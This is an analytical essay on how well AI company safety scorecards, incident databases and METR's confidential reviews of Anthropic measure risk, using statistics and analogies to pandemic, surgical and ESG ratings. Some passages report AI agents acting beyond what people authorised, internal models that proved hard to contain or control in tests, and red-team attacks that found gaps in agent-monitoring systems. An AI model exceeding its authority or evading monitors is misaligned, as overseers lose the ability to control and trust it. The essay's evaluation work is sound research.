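A correlation between framework scores and risk would not show that raising a score reduces risk. Even if high scores went with low risk because careful companies write better frameworks, Cohere could copy the best passages from the other 11 frameworks and raise its score from 8% to around 54% without changing how it tests its models. This is the causal form of Goodhart's law. A better framework reduces risk only if it changes what someone at the company does, perhaps because an engineer can now point to a rule or because California can fine the company for breaking it.

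Researchers could check part of this link by comparing companies' testing promises with the dates of their published test results. Anthropic's and Naver's promises are specific enough for this. Anthropic got 100% for how often it promises to test its models, because it names both a time interval and an increase in computing power that would trigger new tests. Naver got 90% for promising to test every three months or whenever performance rises sixfold. If companies with high scores kept more of their checkable promises than companies with low scores, the scores would predict conduct to some extent, though they could still fail to predict harm.

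The ratings might also reduce risk by shaming companies into improving. Stelling and colleagues say research suggests that companies often respond to public evaluation, but none of the four works they cite is about AI companies. Two are about how a company's social record affects recruitment, one is about naming and shaming corporate offenders, and the fourth, a study of contraceptive knowledge among Nigerian schoolchildren, must have been cited by mistake. SaferAI has most clearly influenced G42's framework, which it helped write, and it could have done that without rating any companies.

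### AI Lab Watch and the GovAI rubric

AI Lab Watch, a scorecard by Zach Stein-Perlman, covers more of what companies do, including their safety research. He rebuilt it from scratch in May 2025 so that readers can click on any score to see the evidence behind it. At the same time, AI Lab Watch announced a companion site on companies' tests for dangerous capabilities and described the site as almost the only analysis of its kind.

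Stein-Perlman (2025), in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, said he didn't "feel great about the numbers" and saw the site mostly as a collection of information. Zac Hatfield-Dodds of Anthropic asked why, in that case, it had so many numbers. Stein-Perlman answered that they were much better than nothing and better than any existing substitute. Another reader asked what a score of 100%, 50% or 37% would mean, and got no answer in the thread. One of the site's designers said the numbers helped people find the interesting parts, usually where companies differed most or where a score was unusually high or low.

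The designer's defence is good, but it supports only a modest use of the scores. Readers can use a score to find the right evidence even if it measures nothing precisely. Anyone who quotes a score as a measure of a company's safety still needs to answer the reader's question. SaferAI partly answers it by defining each step of its scale, but it doesn't say what an overall score of 34% means for the chance of an accident.

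In 2024, Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung proposed a grading rubric for safety frameworks, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). It has seven broad criteria, such as robustness, each graded from A to F. They didn't grade any companies. Stelling and colleagues object that broad criteria don't specify which practices would satisfy them, and they expect frameworks that do well on their own 65 criteria to do well on the rubric too. People who haven't seen SaferAI's scores could easily test this prediction by grading the same 12 frameworks with the rubric. If the two rankings differed widely, SaferAI might be rewarding detail that experts don't consider important.

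### Rank correlations between the scorecards

If several scorecards measure how responsibly companies behave, they should rank the companies similarly. Five companies appear in all three of SaferAI's ratings, the Winter 2025 AI Safety Index and the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index. The table ranks only these five, from 1 to 5. Its last column comes from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), in which Meta overtook xAI.

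| Company | SaferAI | Safety Index, Winter 2025 | Transparency Index, 2025 | Safety Index, Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Google DeepMind | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Meta | 3 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| xAI | 5 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

SaferAI's ranking of the five companies has a Spearman's correlation of 0.7 with the Winter 2025 Safety Index and 0.7 with the Transparency Index. The two indices have a correlation of 0.8 with each other. For five companies, the correlation is again 1 − S/20, where S is the sum of the squared differences in rank. Between SaferAI and the Safety Index, Meta's rank differs by two, and those of Google DeepMind and xAI differ by one each, so S is 4 + 1 + 1 = 6.

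These correlations are based on only five companies, so even a high value could arise by chance. Five companies can be ranked in 120 ways. Of these, 14 have a correlation of 0.7 or higher with SaferAI's ranking, and another 14 have a correlation of -0.7 or lower. A random ranking would therefore have a correlation at least this strong, in either direction, 28 times in 120, which gives an exact two-sided p-value of about 0.23. Even a correlation of 0.9 would have a p-value of 0.08, so only a perfect match or a perfect reversal could fall below the usual threshold of 0.05.

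The correlations also depend on near-ties. In Winter 2025, xAI was ahead of Meta by 0.07 on a scale that goes up to 4.3. If those two had swapped places, the correlation with SaferAI would have been 0.9, as it is with the Summer 2026 order. If Google DeepMind then overtook Meta in SaferAI's ratings, where they are one point apart, the rankings would match perfectly. The scorecards rank Anthropic first and xAI last or next to last, but a comparison of five companies can't show much more than that.

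Rank correlations also ignore how high or low the companies score on each scorecard. SaferAI rated Anthropic's framework much higher than Google DeepMind's, at 34% to 20%, but the reviewers for the AI Safety Index gave both companies a C+ for their frameworks in Winter 2025.

### Why SaferAI puts Meta above Google DeepMind

Only SaferAI ranks Meta above Google DeepMind. The two indices and AI Lab Watch put Google DeepMind ahead. AI Lab Watch gave it 20% and Meta 5%.

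In SaferAI's first ratings, from October 2024, Google DeepMind had twice Meta's score. By July 2025 Meta had overtaken it, Semafor reported. In the meantime, Meta had published its first safety framework, and SaferAI had stopped counting model cards and research papers. Google DeepMind responded that the ratings didn't take all of its safety efforts into account. That is true. SaferAI narrowed the scope on purpose, because large companies publish more, which would have favoured them, and because a research paper may describe a single experiment that the company never repeated. The change probably hurt Google DeepMind more than Meta, because Google DeepMind does a lot of safety research.

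Within the frameworks, Meta's biggest advantage over Google DeepMind is in risk modelling, or working out step by step how a harm could come about. Meta scores 41% and Google DeepMind 13%, a difference worth 2.8 points in the overall score. The criterion on describing a risk tolerance in words, where Meta scores 75% and Google DeepMind 10%, adds another 1.5 points, which is more than Meta's overall lead of about one point.

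Google DeepMind does better on some of the most serious risks. It scores 22% for measures against loss of control, compared with 8% for Meta, but this is worth only half a point in the total. It is also the only company to set tiered thresholds for a model that might undermine human control. A reader who cares most about that danger could reasonably rank Google DeepMind first based on SaferAI's scores.

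A one-point difference may also be smaller than the margin of error. The Future of Life Institute's *Risk Identification* (2025), a score sheet from the July 2025 AI Safety Index that uses SaferAI's criteria, gives Meta 33% for risk identification, while SaferAI's 2026 revision gives it 23%. The revised paper says that xAI and Google DeepMind updated their frameworks during the analysis, but doesn't mention an update from Meta. If Meta's text was the same both times, SaferAI's score for it changed by 10 points on one of the four groups, which is 2.5 points overall.

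Stelling and colleagues say that the scorecards complement each other because they measure different aspects of safety practice. That is a fair explanation of the disagreement over Meta. But if SaferAI measures written commitments and the AI Safety Index measures something broader, agreement between them is not evidence that either one measures its own subject well. Agreement would count as support only if both scorecards were supposed to measure the same thing, and then the disagreement over Meta would mean that at least one of them is wrong.

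### Shared sources

The scorecards also share some of their analysis. SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute both published ratings on 17 July 2025, and the institute's analysis of safety frameworks came from SaferAI. The institute's score sheet uses the same weights as SaferAI's, including 40% of risk identification for known risks and 20% for unknown ones. Semafor told its readers that the two analyses aligned, but on frameworks both gave SaferAI's opinion.

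In later editions, the institute's reviewers gave their own grades but still used SaferAI's indicators. The index has also used AI Lab Watch's list of companies' safety research. SaferAI cites AI Lab Watch as its source for Grok 4 exceeding the thresholds in xAI's draft.

Even if the scorecards never copied from each other, they would still rely mostly on the same public documents. The main exceptions are the responses to the institute's survey and the reports for the Transparency Index, which the companies also write. A company with a large policy team can score well on all the scorecards without being any safer.

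The size of this effect can be worked out with the same arithmetic as for chains of proxies. Suppose that two scorecards each have a correlation of 0.3 with how safely companies actually behave. If their errors were unrelated, they would have a correlation of only 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 with each other. Now suppose that both also respond to how well a company writes, so that their errors have a correlation of 0.67. The correlation between the scorecards becomes

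0.09 + 0.91 × 0.67 ≈ 0.70.

That is about what SaferAI and the two indices show. If the errors were unrelated, the same 0.70 correlation between scorecards would mean that each had a correlation of about 0.84 with actual behaviour, making them excellent measures. We can't tell from the rankings alone which case is true. Another scorecard would help only if it used different evidence. According to eWeek, UC Berkeley published a separate assessment of leading developers' risk management in April 2026. If its researchers read the same frameworks, their agreement with SaferAI would add little.

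Disagreement between scorecards with shared sources is more informative, because shared sources should make their scores more alike. Google DeepMind published a new version of its framework in September 2025. SaferAI lowered several of the company's scores because of changes such as removing the names of the three internal councils that oversee the framework, and replacing a threshold of roughly doubling the pace of AI research with the phrase "substantially accelerating". The company's overall score stayed at 20%. Over the same period, its grade for safety frameworks in the AI Safety Index rose from D+ to C+, perhaps largely because the institute's own reviewers had taken over the scoring. Both organisations were applying the same indicators to the same public document, so a company's score can depend heavily on who does the scoring.

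## Incident records and reviews with inside access

SaferAI and the other scorecards mostly rate what companies write about themselves. Incident records and confidential reviews give more direct evidence of risk. An incident record covers harm that has already happened, and a reviewer with inside access can see test results and internal models that the company doesn't publish.

### What incident databases count

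The AI Incident Database, launched in 2020, is an open collection of cases in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did. People submit cases, mostly from the news, and human editors decide whether AI was involved enough to count. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the database's totals at 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, a rise of 55%. The yearly total was below 100 until 2022. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that automatically collects incidents from news in many languages. By January 2026 it was averaging 326 a month, about eleven times the AI Incident Database's monthly rate for 2025. Neither is close to a full count, and the AI Incident Database leans towards English-language media and well-publicised cases.

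Incidents in the count can involve very different amounts of harm. Stanford HAI's examples from 2025 include antisemitic posts by xAI's chatbot Grok, a wave of romance scams that used faked videos of a Chinese actor, and websites that impersonated a bankrupt fabric retailer. Only the first is clearly the fault of a particular AI company. In the other two, criminals used AI tools that could have come from almost anyone, so it would be hard to turn the total of 362 incidents into scores for companies.

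Counts can also rise when AI isn't getting any worse. If a chatbot fails once in a million conversations, ten times as many conversations will produce ten times as many failures. Press attention matters too, because both databases depend on journalists. A survey by Stanford HAI and the consultancy McKinsey suggests that the database totals exaggerate the trend. The share of organisations reporting an AI incident was 8% in both 2024 and 2025, while the AI Incident Database's total rose by more than half. (Something did get worse in the survey: among organisations that had incidents, the share with three to five of them rose from 30% to 50%.)

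### Dividing incidents by usage

Road safety statisticians allow for growing traffic by counting deaths per mile driven. In July 2026, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues tried to make a similar adjustment for AI in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a paper about how to insure AI agents. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks.

They built two indices that both start at 1 in 2023. The incident index averages four series: generative AI cases from the AI Incident Database, lawsuits over such systems, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's own figures on harmful content and banned accounts. The usage index averages figures for users, messages and tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) with business spending on AI models, which counts double. By 2025 the incident index had reached 3.77 and the usage index 19.26. The ratio is

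3.77 / 19.26 ≈ 0.196,

so recorded incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% in two years.

Trout and colleagues recalculated the ratio 45 times, leaving out one or two of the nine series each time, and it fell in 44 cases. That count overstates how thoroughly the result was tested, because 15 of the versions leave out only usage series and so don't test the incident index, and only six remove two of the index's four parts. The exception is one of those six. It leaves out the database and the lawsuits, so only the companies' own figures remain, and the incident index for 2025 jumps from 3.77 to 145.8. Trout and colleagues attribute this to missing data for 2023, which is probably right, but the result still depends on including at least one of the series that come from newspapers and courts.

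The fall is much smaller within one company. Between 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's moderation figures grew 5.1-fold and daily messages to ChatGPT grew 5.8-fold, so moderation per message fell by about 12%. This figure may understate the improvement, because a company that spends more on detection finds more violations.

Trout and colleagues call the construct validity of the incident index weak. The index combines harms that happened, misuse that companies stopped, and harms alleged in court. A company that bans more accounts raises the index, even if the bans prevented harm. The researchers also had to remove one of OpenAI's bulk actions by hand. OpenAI had dropped a feature that let people find shared chats, and deleting the links to those chats made up over 80% of the moderation actions it took on its own initiative in 2024.

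Underreporting alone could explain the whole 80% fall. Trout and colleagues suspect that a shrinking share of incidents gets into the news as AI becomes routine. If AI had become no safer per use, incidents would have grown about 19-fold, but the index would still be 3.77 if the share of incidents that reached the records had dropped by 80%. That drop is large but not absurd. A chatbot that invented a refund policy in 2022 made international news, but few editors would run that story today.

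The paper concludes only that usage is rising much faster than recorded incidents. Even if AI has become safer per use, recorded incidents nearly quadrupled, and the worst ones became more serious, with people suing over deaths by 2025. The ratio of incidents to usage gives a death and a bad refund the same weight, and it includes no catastrophes, which are too rare to count.

### When a company publishes its own failures

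The public hears of some incidents inside a company only if the company discloses them. By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its own AI agents misbehaving, broadly by going beyond what people had authorised them to do. Most of the cases were from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026). A competitor that had published only two cases would look better, even if it had had just as many and had not disclosed or noticed the rest.

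Here is an example with two invented companies whose agents misbehave equally often.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks done by agents in a year | 10 million | 10 million |
| Incidents that happened | 40 | 40 |
| Incidents the company noticed | 30 | 8 |
| Incidents it published | 20 | 4 |
| Published incidents per million tasks | 2.0 | 0.4 |

Ranking the companies by published incidents puts B first, with a fifth of A's rate, while ranking them by transparency puts A first. Both companies had four actual incidents per million tasks, so neither ranking shows which is safer, and dividing the published counts by usage doesn't help. If A halved its actual incidents the next year and kept reporting the same share, it would publish 10 and still look two and a half times as bad as B. The easiest way for A to improve its record would be to stop looking for incidents, which is the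 kind of corruption Campbell warned about.

Trout and colleagues recommend mandatory disclosure of severe incidents, along with an anonymous, voluntary database like the one NASA runs for aviation. A legal duty to disclose would make B publish the eight incidents it noticed, but not the 32 it missed.

To correct for missed incidents, an outsider would have to measure what share each company misses. Suppose company A noticed 30 incidents and company B noticed 8, and testers then staged 20 harmless incidents at each. If A's monitors caught 15 of the staged incidents, A notices about three-quarters of its incidents, so its 30 imply about 40 in all. If B's monitors caught 4, B notices about a fifth, so its 8 also imply about 40. Real incidents may be harder to spot than staged ones, and if so, both estimates would be too low.

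METR, the non-profit evaluator that tracks safety frameworks, reported in March 2026 that a staff member had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring its agents. In October it reported a similar exercise at OpenAI, carried out with someone from Redwood Research. Both exercises uncovered new vulnerabilities. A company's low incident count means little until someone has tested its monitoring this way.

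### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR also reviewed confidential data for a much broader study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. If models help build their successors, dangerous capabilities could arrive before safeguards are ready.

A METR team equal to about two and a half full-time people worked on the assessment of Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores (including those of unreleased models), training compute, staffing and AI use. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that Anthropic could decline individual requests, and that METR neither asked for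 nor got a chance to try the unreleased models. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its released models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. It said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many capability benchmarks. Scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

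Other ways of analysing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR said the lower figure could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration, and guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of it. Outsiders can't check this judgement because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative: estimates of algorithmic progress, details of possible bottlenecks, and forecasts. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. That concern is reasonable, since a detailed account of how Anthropic doubled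 its pace would help others do the same.

Partway through the review, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion on this. The check would have measured the company's safety effort much better than a count of staff or papers, because computing power is expensive and a company can't raise the figure by changing job titles.

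### The terms of inside access

Its agreement with Anthropic allowed METR to say publicly that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, so readers know roughly what kind of evidence they are missing.

Another METR review, published two weeks earlier, had weaker terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication. Anthropic didn't use the veto or redact anything. But a right to veto makes a set of published reviews less informative, even if each one is honest. If a company vetoes the three most critical of ten reviews, the public sees only the seven more favorable ones and may not know that the others exist. METR expects its future work with Anthropic to have different terms.

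A reviewer also has a reason to be tactful. METR acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies, but its record so far includes some blunt criticism. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research and found that the evidence did not support the conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but based on other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

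### The August risk report

The new assessment also let METR compare Anthropic's public statements with what it had written privately. In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below 2, which it considered more likely too high than too low, though it said it was plausible that the company had exceeded a factor of 2 overall. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

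The factor of 2 matters because it is a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and if automation is a plausible cause. The public sentence was literally true of a figure of 1.97, but the estimate is so uncertain that a value just below 2 is hardly evidence that the company is below the threshold.

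METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found that the August report understated the acceleration. METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low catastrophic risk, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the early warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the project and did not see the unredacted report, thinks Anthropic had crossed it by November.

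That same week, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it might "imminently meet" the threshold, and within days it said it had. METR's review may have hastened these disclosures, but a company about to sell shares also has legal reasons to make them.

### What public documents could have shown

A scorecard based on public documents could have recorded that Anthropic publishes risk reports, invited METR in, and redacted much of the evidence. The first two would probably earn it credit for good practice. A scorer judging the pace of research in August would have had the sentence about a factor of 2 to go on. The Future of Life Institute says it has to assume that official reports are truthful.

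Tests of released models would have helped only partly. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that someone looking only at public models could argue that the pace jumped once, with Anthropic's Mythos, and otherwise didn't change. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Scores from recent internal models rule out that reading and raise the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

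Public documents were also useful. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 with its model Claude Opus 5.5 about six weeks before METR's report. A careful reader could have combined this with the August report and guessed a figure between 1.5 and 2, which is inside METR's range of 1.3 to 3. METR's access did more to support the estimate than to change it. Before November, the public had only the company's word, but now it also has the word of an outside team that, according to Mowshowitz, had not expected to find substantial acceleration.

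Companies would still be hard to compare on a scorecard that included METR's findings, because METR has published no equivalent assessment of OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Only Anthropic has an independent estimate of its acceleration on record. As with published incidents, a company that gives reviewers access may look worse than one that doesn't.

### The auditors promised under the White House Accord

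Anthropic invited METR voluntarily. Chan and Huamani (2026) observe in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that most of what the public knows about AI's risks comes from the companies, which the Trump administration has encouraged to police themselves. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed on 29 September 2026, could make outside review more regular. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams by 31 December.

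Little is known about the standards these auditors will apply. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring the auditors. A company could therefore choose its auditor before anyone has decided what the auditor must check.

The phrase "internal controls" suggests a limited audit. In accounting, an audit of internal controls checks whether a company has sound procedures and follows them. An auditor doing the same at an AI company could confirm whether it runs the tests promised in its safety framework, which no public scorecard can verify. But a company could pass with a very dangerous model, as long as its staff had followed the procedures.

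METR's experience suggests that an audit under the coming standards will be worth more if the auditor can insist on seeing evidence and publish its conclusions without the company's permission. Who pays the auditor also matters, because an auditor that a company hires can lose the contract. METR takes no money from the companies it reviews. The Accord is voluntary, so a company that dislikes its auditor's findings might also withdraw from it.

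### Good practice and high hazard

Anthropic and OpenAI hold the top two places in the AI Safety Index. Yet Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that many of their employees no longer believe the companies' strongest internal models can be released safely. Both companies have internal models that are far more powerful than their public ones and have been hard to contain or control in tests. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, and others want training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

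These concerns are consistent with the index, which rates practices, because the employees are worried about a hazard, meaning how much harm a system could do. A laboratory that stores smallpox may have far better procedures than one that grows yeast and still be more dangerous to its neighbors.

Suppose that risk is the harm a company's models could do multiplied by the chance that its safeguards fail. A careful company has models that could do 100 units of harm, and its safeguards have a 5% chance of failing. A careless company has weaker models that could do 10 units of harm, and its safeguards have a 30% chance of failing. The expected harm is

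100 × 0.05 = 5 for the careful company, and 10 × 0.30 = 3 for the careless one.

If grades are meant to reward good practice, the careful company deserves the better one, because its safeguards are six times less likely to fail. But it is also more likely to cause a catastrophe, so the grades would mislead anyone who used them to judge that risk.

The Axios report is also consistent with part of the index. The reviewers gave both companies only a D+ for existential safety, which includes control of very powerful AI. A company that finds its models hard to control in internal tests is at least running such tests. Without them, its staff would have less evidence to worry about. The report would be evidence against the index if it showed that the practices behind the higher grades did not exist or did not work, for example if Anthropic had skipped tests it claimed to have run.

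Employees' fears are also a proxy. Unlike the index's reviewers, these employees have seen the models. But "many" employees could mean fifty or a thousand, and companies known for taking safety seriously attract people who already worry about AI. Employees at two companies could be equally alarmed even if the danger differs, and employees at a third might be silent only because they know less or don't talk to reporters.

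A published rating could show a company's grade for safeguards and, separately, its strongest model's results on dangerous-capability tests. Those test results would have to come from the company or from a reviewer with inside access, because outsiders can't test a model that the company hasn't released.

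## Scorecards in other fields checked against outcomes

No one has tested AI scorecards against catastrophes, because the scorecards are too new and catastrophes are too rare. But researchers have tested scorecards for countries, surgeons and polluting companies against outcomes that include deaths, toxic emissions and fines.

### Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19 deaths

The Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, both American, published the Global Health Security Index in October 2019, about two months before COVID-19 appeared. It used 140 questions to score 195 countries from 0 to 100 on how well they could prevent, detect and respond to epidemics. The average score was 40.2, and the United States came first with 83.5.

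Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, compared countries' scores on both measures with their reported COVID-19 deaths per million people up to 1 July 2020. Countries with higher Global Health Security index scores tended to report somewhat more deaths (a correlation of 0.31), though they should have had fewer if the index worked. The correlation was 0.37 for the Joint External Evaluation, a voluntary assessment within the World Health Organization's system.

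The two preparedness scores had convergent validity, with a correlation of 0.82 between them, yet both failed this test. The AI scorecards' rankings of five companies agree about as closely, with correlations of 0.7 to 0.8.

Haider and colleagues also checked whether well-prepared countries found their first case sooner. The number of infected travellers a country was likely to receive from China mattered most. That alone explained about 63% of the variation in timing once the researchers left out Nepal, an outlier, and the preparedness score added very little.

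Reported deaths are a poor test of preparedness, however, because they are a proxy too. Suppose a well-prepared country loses 1,000 people per million and counts 80% of them, while a badly prepared one loses 1,500 and counts 40%. They report 800 and 600, so the first country looks worse although its true death rate was a third lower. Rich countries with high scores also tend to have older populations, and Haider and colleagues found that each extra percentage point of the population aged 65 or over was associated with a death rate about 10% higher.

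*Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* is a reanalysis that corrects for both problems. The table shows how the death rate 300 days after a country's first case changes with each 10-point increase in the index, holding pre-pandemic income constant. A ratio below 1 means a lower death rate at higher scores.

| Deaths counted | Ratio per 10 points | 95% interval |
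|---|---|---|
| Reported deaths | 1.03 | 0.93 to 1.14 |
| Corrected for under-reporting | 0.93 | 0.83 to 1.04 |
| Corrected for under-reporting and age | 0.90 | 0.81 to 1.00 |

The estimate in the last row implies that a country scoring 40 points higher than another would have about a third fewer deaths (0.90⁴ ≈ 0.66). The interval reaches 1.00, however, so the data are also consistent with no link between score and deaths.

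The date of the comparison matters too. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, compared scores with death rates in the larger EU countries and the United Kingdom. The correlation was 0.52 early in the pandemic, had disappeared by the end of 2020, and was −0.55 by July 2021. By then, higher-scoring countries tended to have lower death rates, as the index's makers would have hoped.

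Both corrections are well justified, since an older population or accurate death counts shouldn't count against a country's preparedness score. But researchers chose them after the first results had gone against the index, and the association can be positive or negative depending on the date they pick. *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse* reports that the index failed most published tests. The later findings would be more convincing if researchers had fixed the outcome, the date and the corrections in advance. Organisations that rate AI companies can still do this. The Future of Life Institute, for example, could announce now which recorded harms over the next two years would count against its ranking.

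In an easier test, Boyd, Wilson and Nelson's *Validation analysis of Global Health Security Index (GHSI) scores 2019* found a correlation of −0.56 between the index's scores and deaths from communicable diseases in general. The same scores had failed to predict reported COVID-19 deaths in the first half of 2020. AI scorecards can be tested only against common and fairly small harms, so one could pass in the same way and still mislead people about a catastrophe.

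The GHS Index team answered critics by saying that the pandemic had exposed many of the gaps the index identified, and that the index had rated no country adequately prepared. NTI's *New Study Shows Robust Pandemic Preparedness Strongly Linked to Lower COVID-19 Mortality* (2021) announced the second edition, which again rated every country dangerously unprepared. This is a fair defence of the low scores, but not of the ranking. If every country gets a poor mark, the makers can say they gave warning whichever country suffers most. The AI Safety Index is in the same position, because no company has ever scored above a C+.

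In another statement, the GHS Index team pointed to Iceland, Australia and New Zealand, which scored well in the index's risk environment category and had some of the lowest death rates. All three are island countries, which makes it easier to keep infected travellers out, so they are weak evidence for the index.

### Report cards for heart surgeons

Surgical report cards avoid much of this trouble because they measure deaths directly. In December 1990, New York began publishing each hospital's death rate after bypass surgery, an operation that routes blood around blocked arteries. It added rates for individual surgeons in 1992, and in November of that year Pennsylvania published rates for both hospitals and surgeons. Officials adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, so that surgeons who took hard cases wouldn't look incompetent.

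The first studies of New York's report cards, by Hannan and colleagues (1994) and Peterson and colleagues (1998), found that deaths after surgery fell. Peterson's team estimated that the report cards cut the 30-day death rate by 0.7 percentage points. In *Is More Information Better?*, Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) objected that these studies followed only the patients who had surgery. Surgeons know things about a patient that no database records, so they can improve their adjusted death rate by turning away people who are sicker than they appear in the data.

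In an invented example, surgeons operate on 80 fairly healthy patients, who each have a 2% risk of dying, and 20 very sick ones, whose risk is 10% with surgery and 20% without. Expected deaths total 3.6. After the report cards come out, the surgeons turn away ten of the sick patients and operate on ten more healthy ones, whose risk is 2% with or without surgery. Expected deaths among surgical patients fall to 2.8, which looks like better surgery. But the ten patients they turned away now face a 20% risk instead of 10%, so one more person is expected to die overall.

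To detect this, Dranove and colleagues studied everyone on Medicare, the American insurance programme for the elderly, who went to hospital with a new heart attack between 1987 and 1994, about 1.8 million patients. Heart attacks are emergencies, so hospitals can't easily choose who arrives. They compared how outcomes changed in New York and Pennsylvania with how they changed in other states, and used patients' hospital costs in the previous year to measure how ill they had been.

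Surgeons shifted towards healthier patients. By this measure, bypass patients in the two states became about 4 to 5% less ill relative to those elsewhere, while heart attack patients overall did not. The extra bypass operations all went to people who had not been in hospital the year before. Among those who had been, the share who returned to hospital with heart failure within a year rose by about 2 percentage points, from roughly 9%. Their death rate also rose in one version of the analysis, but not significantly in the other, so the evidence that the report cards increased deaths is weaker than the evidence that they worsened the health of sick patients.

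When Dranove and colleagues repeated their analysis on surgical patients alone, they reproduced the earlier favorable result, with deaths within a year down by about one percentage point. The earlier researchers had counted correctly, but the report cards had changed which patients had surgery.

One benefit was that teaching hospitals, which may be better equipped for hard cases, treated a larger share of the sickest patients. The study covers at most four years after publication began, and over a longer period poor surgeons might improve or stop performing the operation. Healthcare Economist's *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores* (2012) concludes from this study and a later one that when report cards are public, surgeons select patients and quality also improves. It is hard to publish a score that encourages people to improve without also encouraging them to cheat.

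Dranove and colleagues suggest reporting on everyone who has an illness instead of everyone who has an operation. California and Wisconsin did this, and the researchers found no robust sign of selection there. But those states used cruder data, and surgeons may have ignored the results.

An AI company can similarly influence what outsiders rate. It can nominate its best-documented model as its flagship for the transparency index, or keep its most dangerous model for internal use, where outsiders see least. Rating every large model a company trains, released or not, would be the equivalent of reporting on every heart attack patient.

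A surgeon who turns away a patient to protect a grade leaves that patient worse off, but an AI company that drops a very dangerous model for the same reason probably makes everyone else safer, unless a competitor builds the model anyway.

### Why ESG ratings disagree

ESG ratings score companies on their environmental, social and governance conduct, mostly for investors. They resemble AI scorecards more closely than surgical report cards do, because ESG has no agreed outcome, such as death, to check ratings against. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six agencies' ratings of the same 924 companies. Correlations between pairs of agencies ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54, compared with about 0.99 for credit ratings. The paper attributes the difference partly to the clear definition of a credit rating, which is about the chance that a borrower defaults,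 and partly to financial reporting standards that have matured over a century.

They split the disagreement into three parts. Scope divergence arises when one agency covers a subject that another leaves out. Measurement divergence arises when two agencies score the same subject differently, and weight divergence when they disagree about how much a subject matters.

Suppose agency A gives labour practices a weight of 0.6 and lobbying 0.4, while agency B gives labour practices 0.4 and water use 0.6. A judges a company's labour practices by staff turnover and scores them at 2. B judges them by court cases and scores them at −1. The company gets 1 for lobbying and 0.5 for water, so its totals are

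A: 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6

B: 0.4 × (−1) + 0.6 × 0.5 = −0.1.

The two agencies' ratings differ by 1.7. Scope accounts for 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 of this gap, which comes from the subjects that only one agency covers. Measurement accounts for 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, the gap that their different scores for labour practices would produce if both agencies gave that subject the same weight, say 0.5. Weight accounts for the remaining 0.1.

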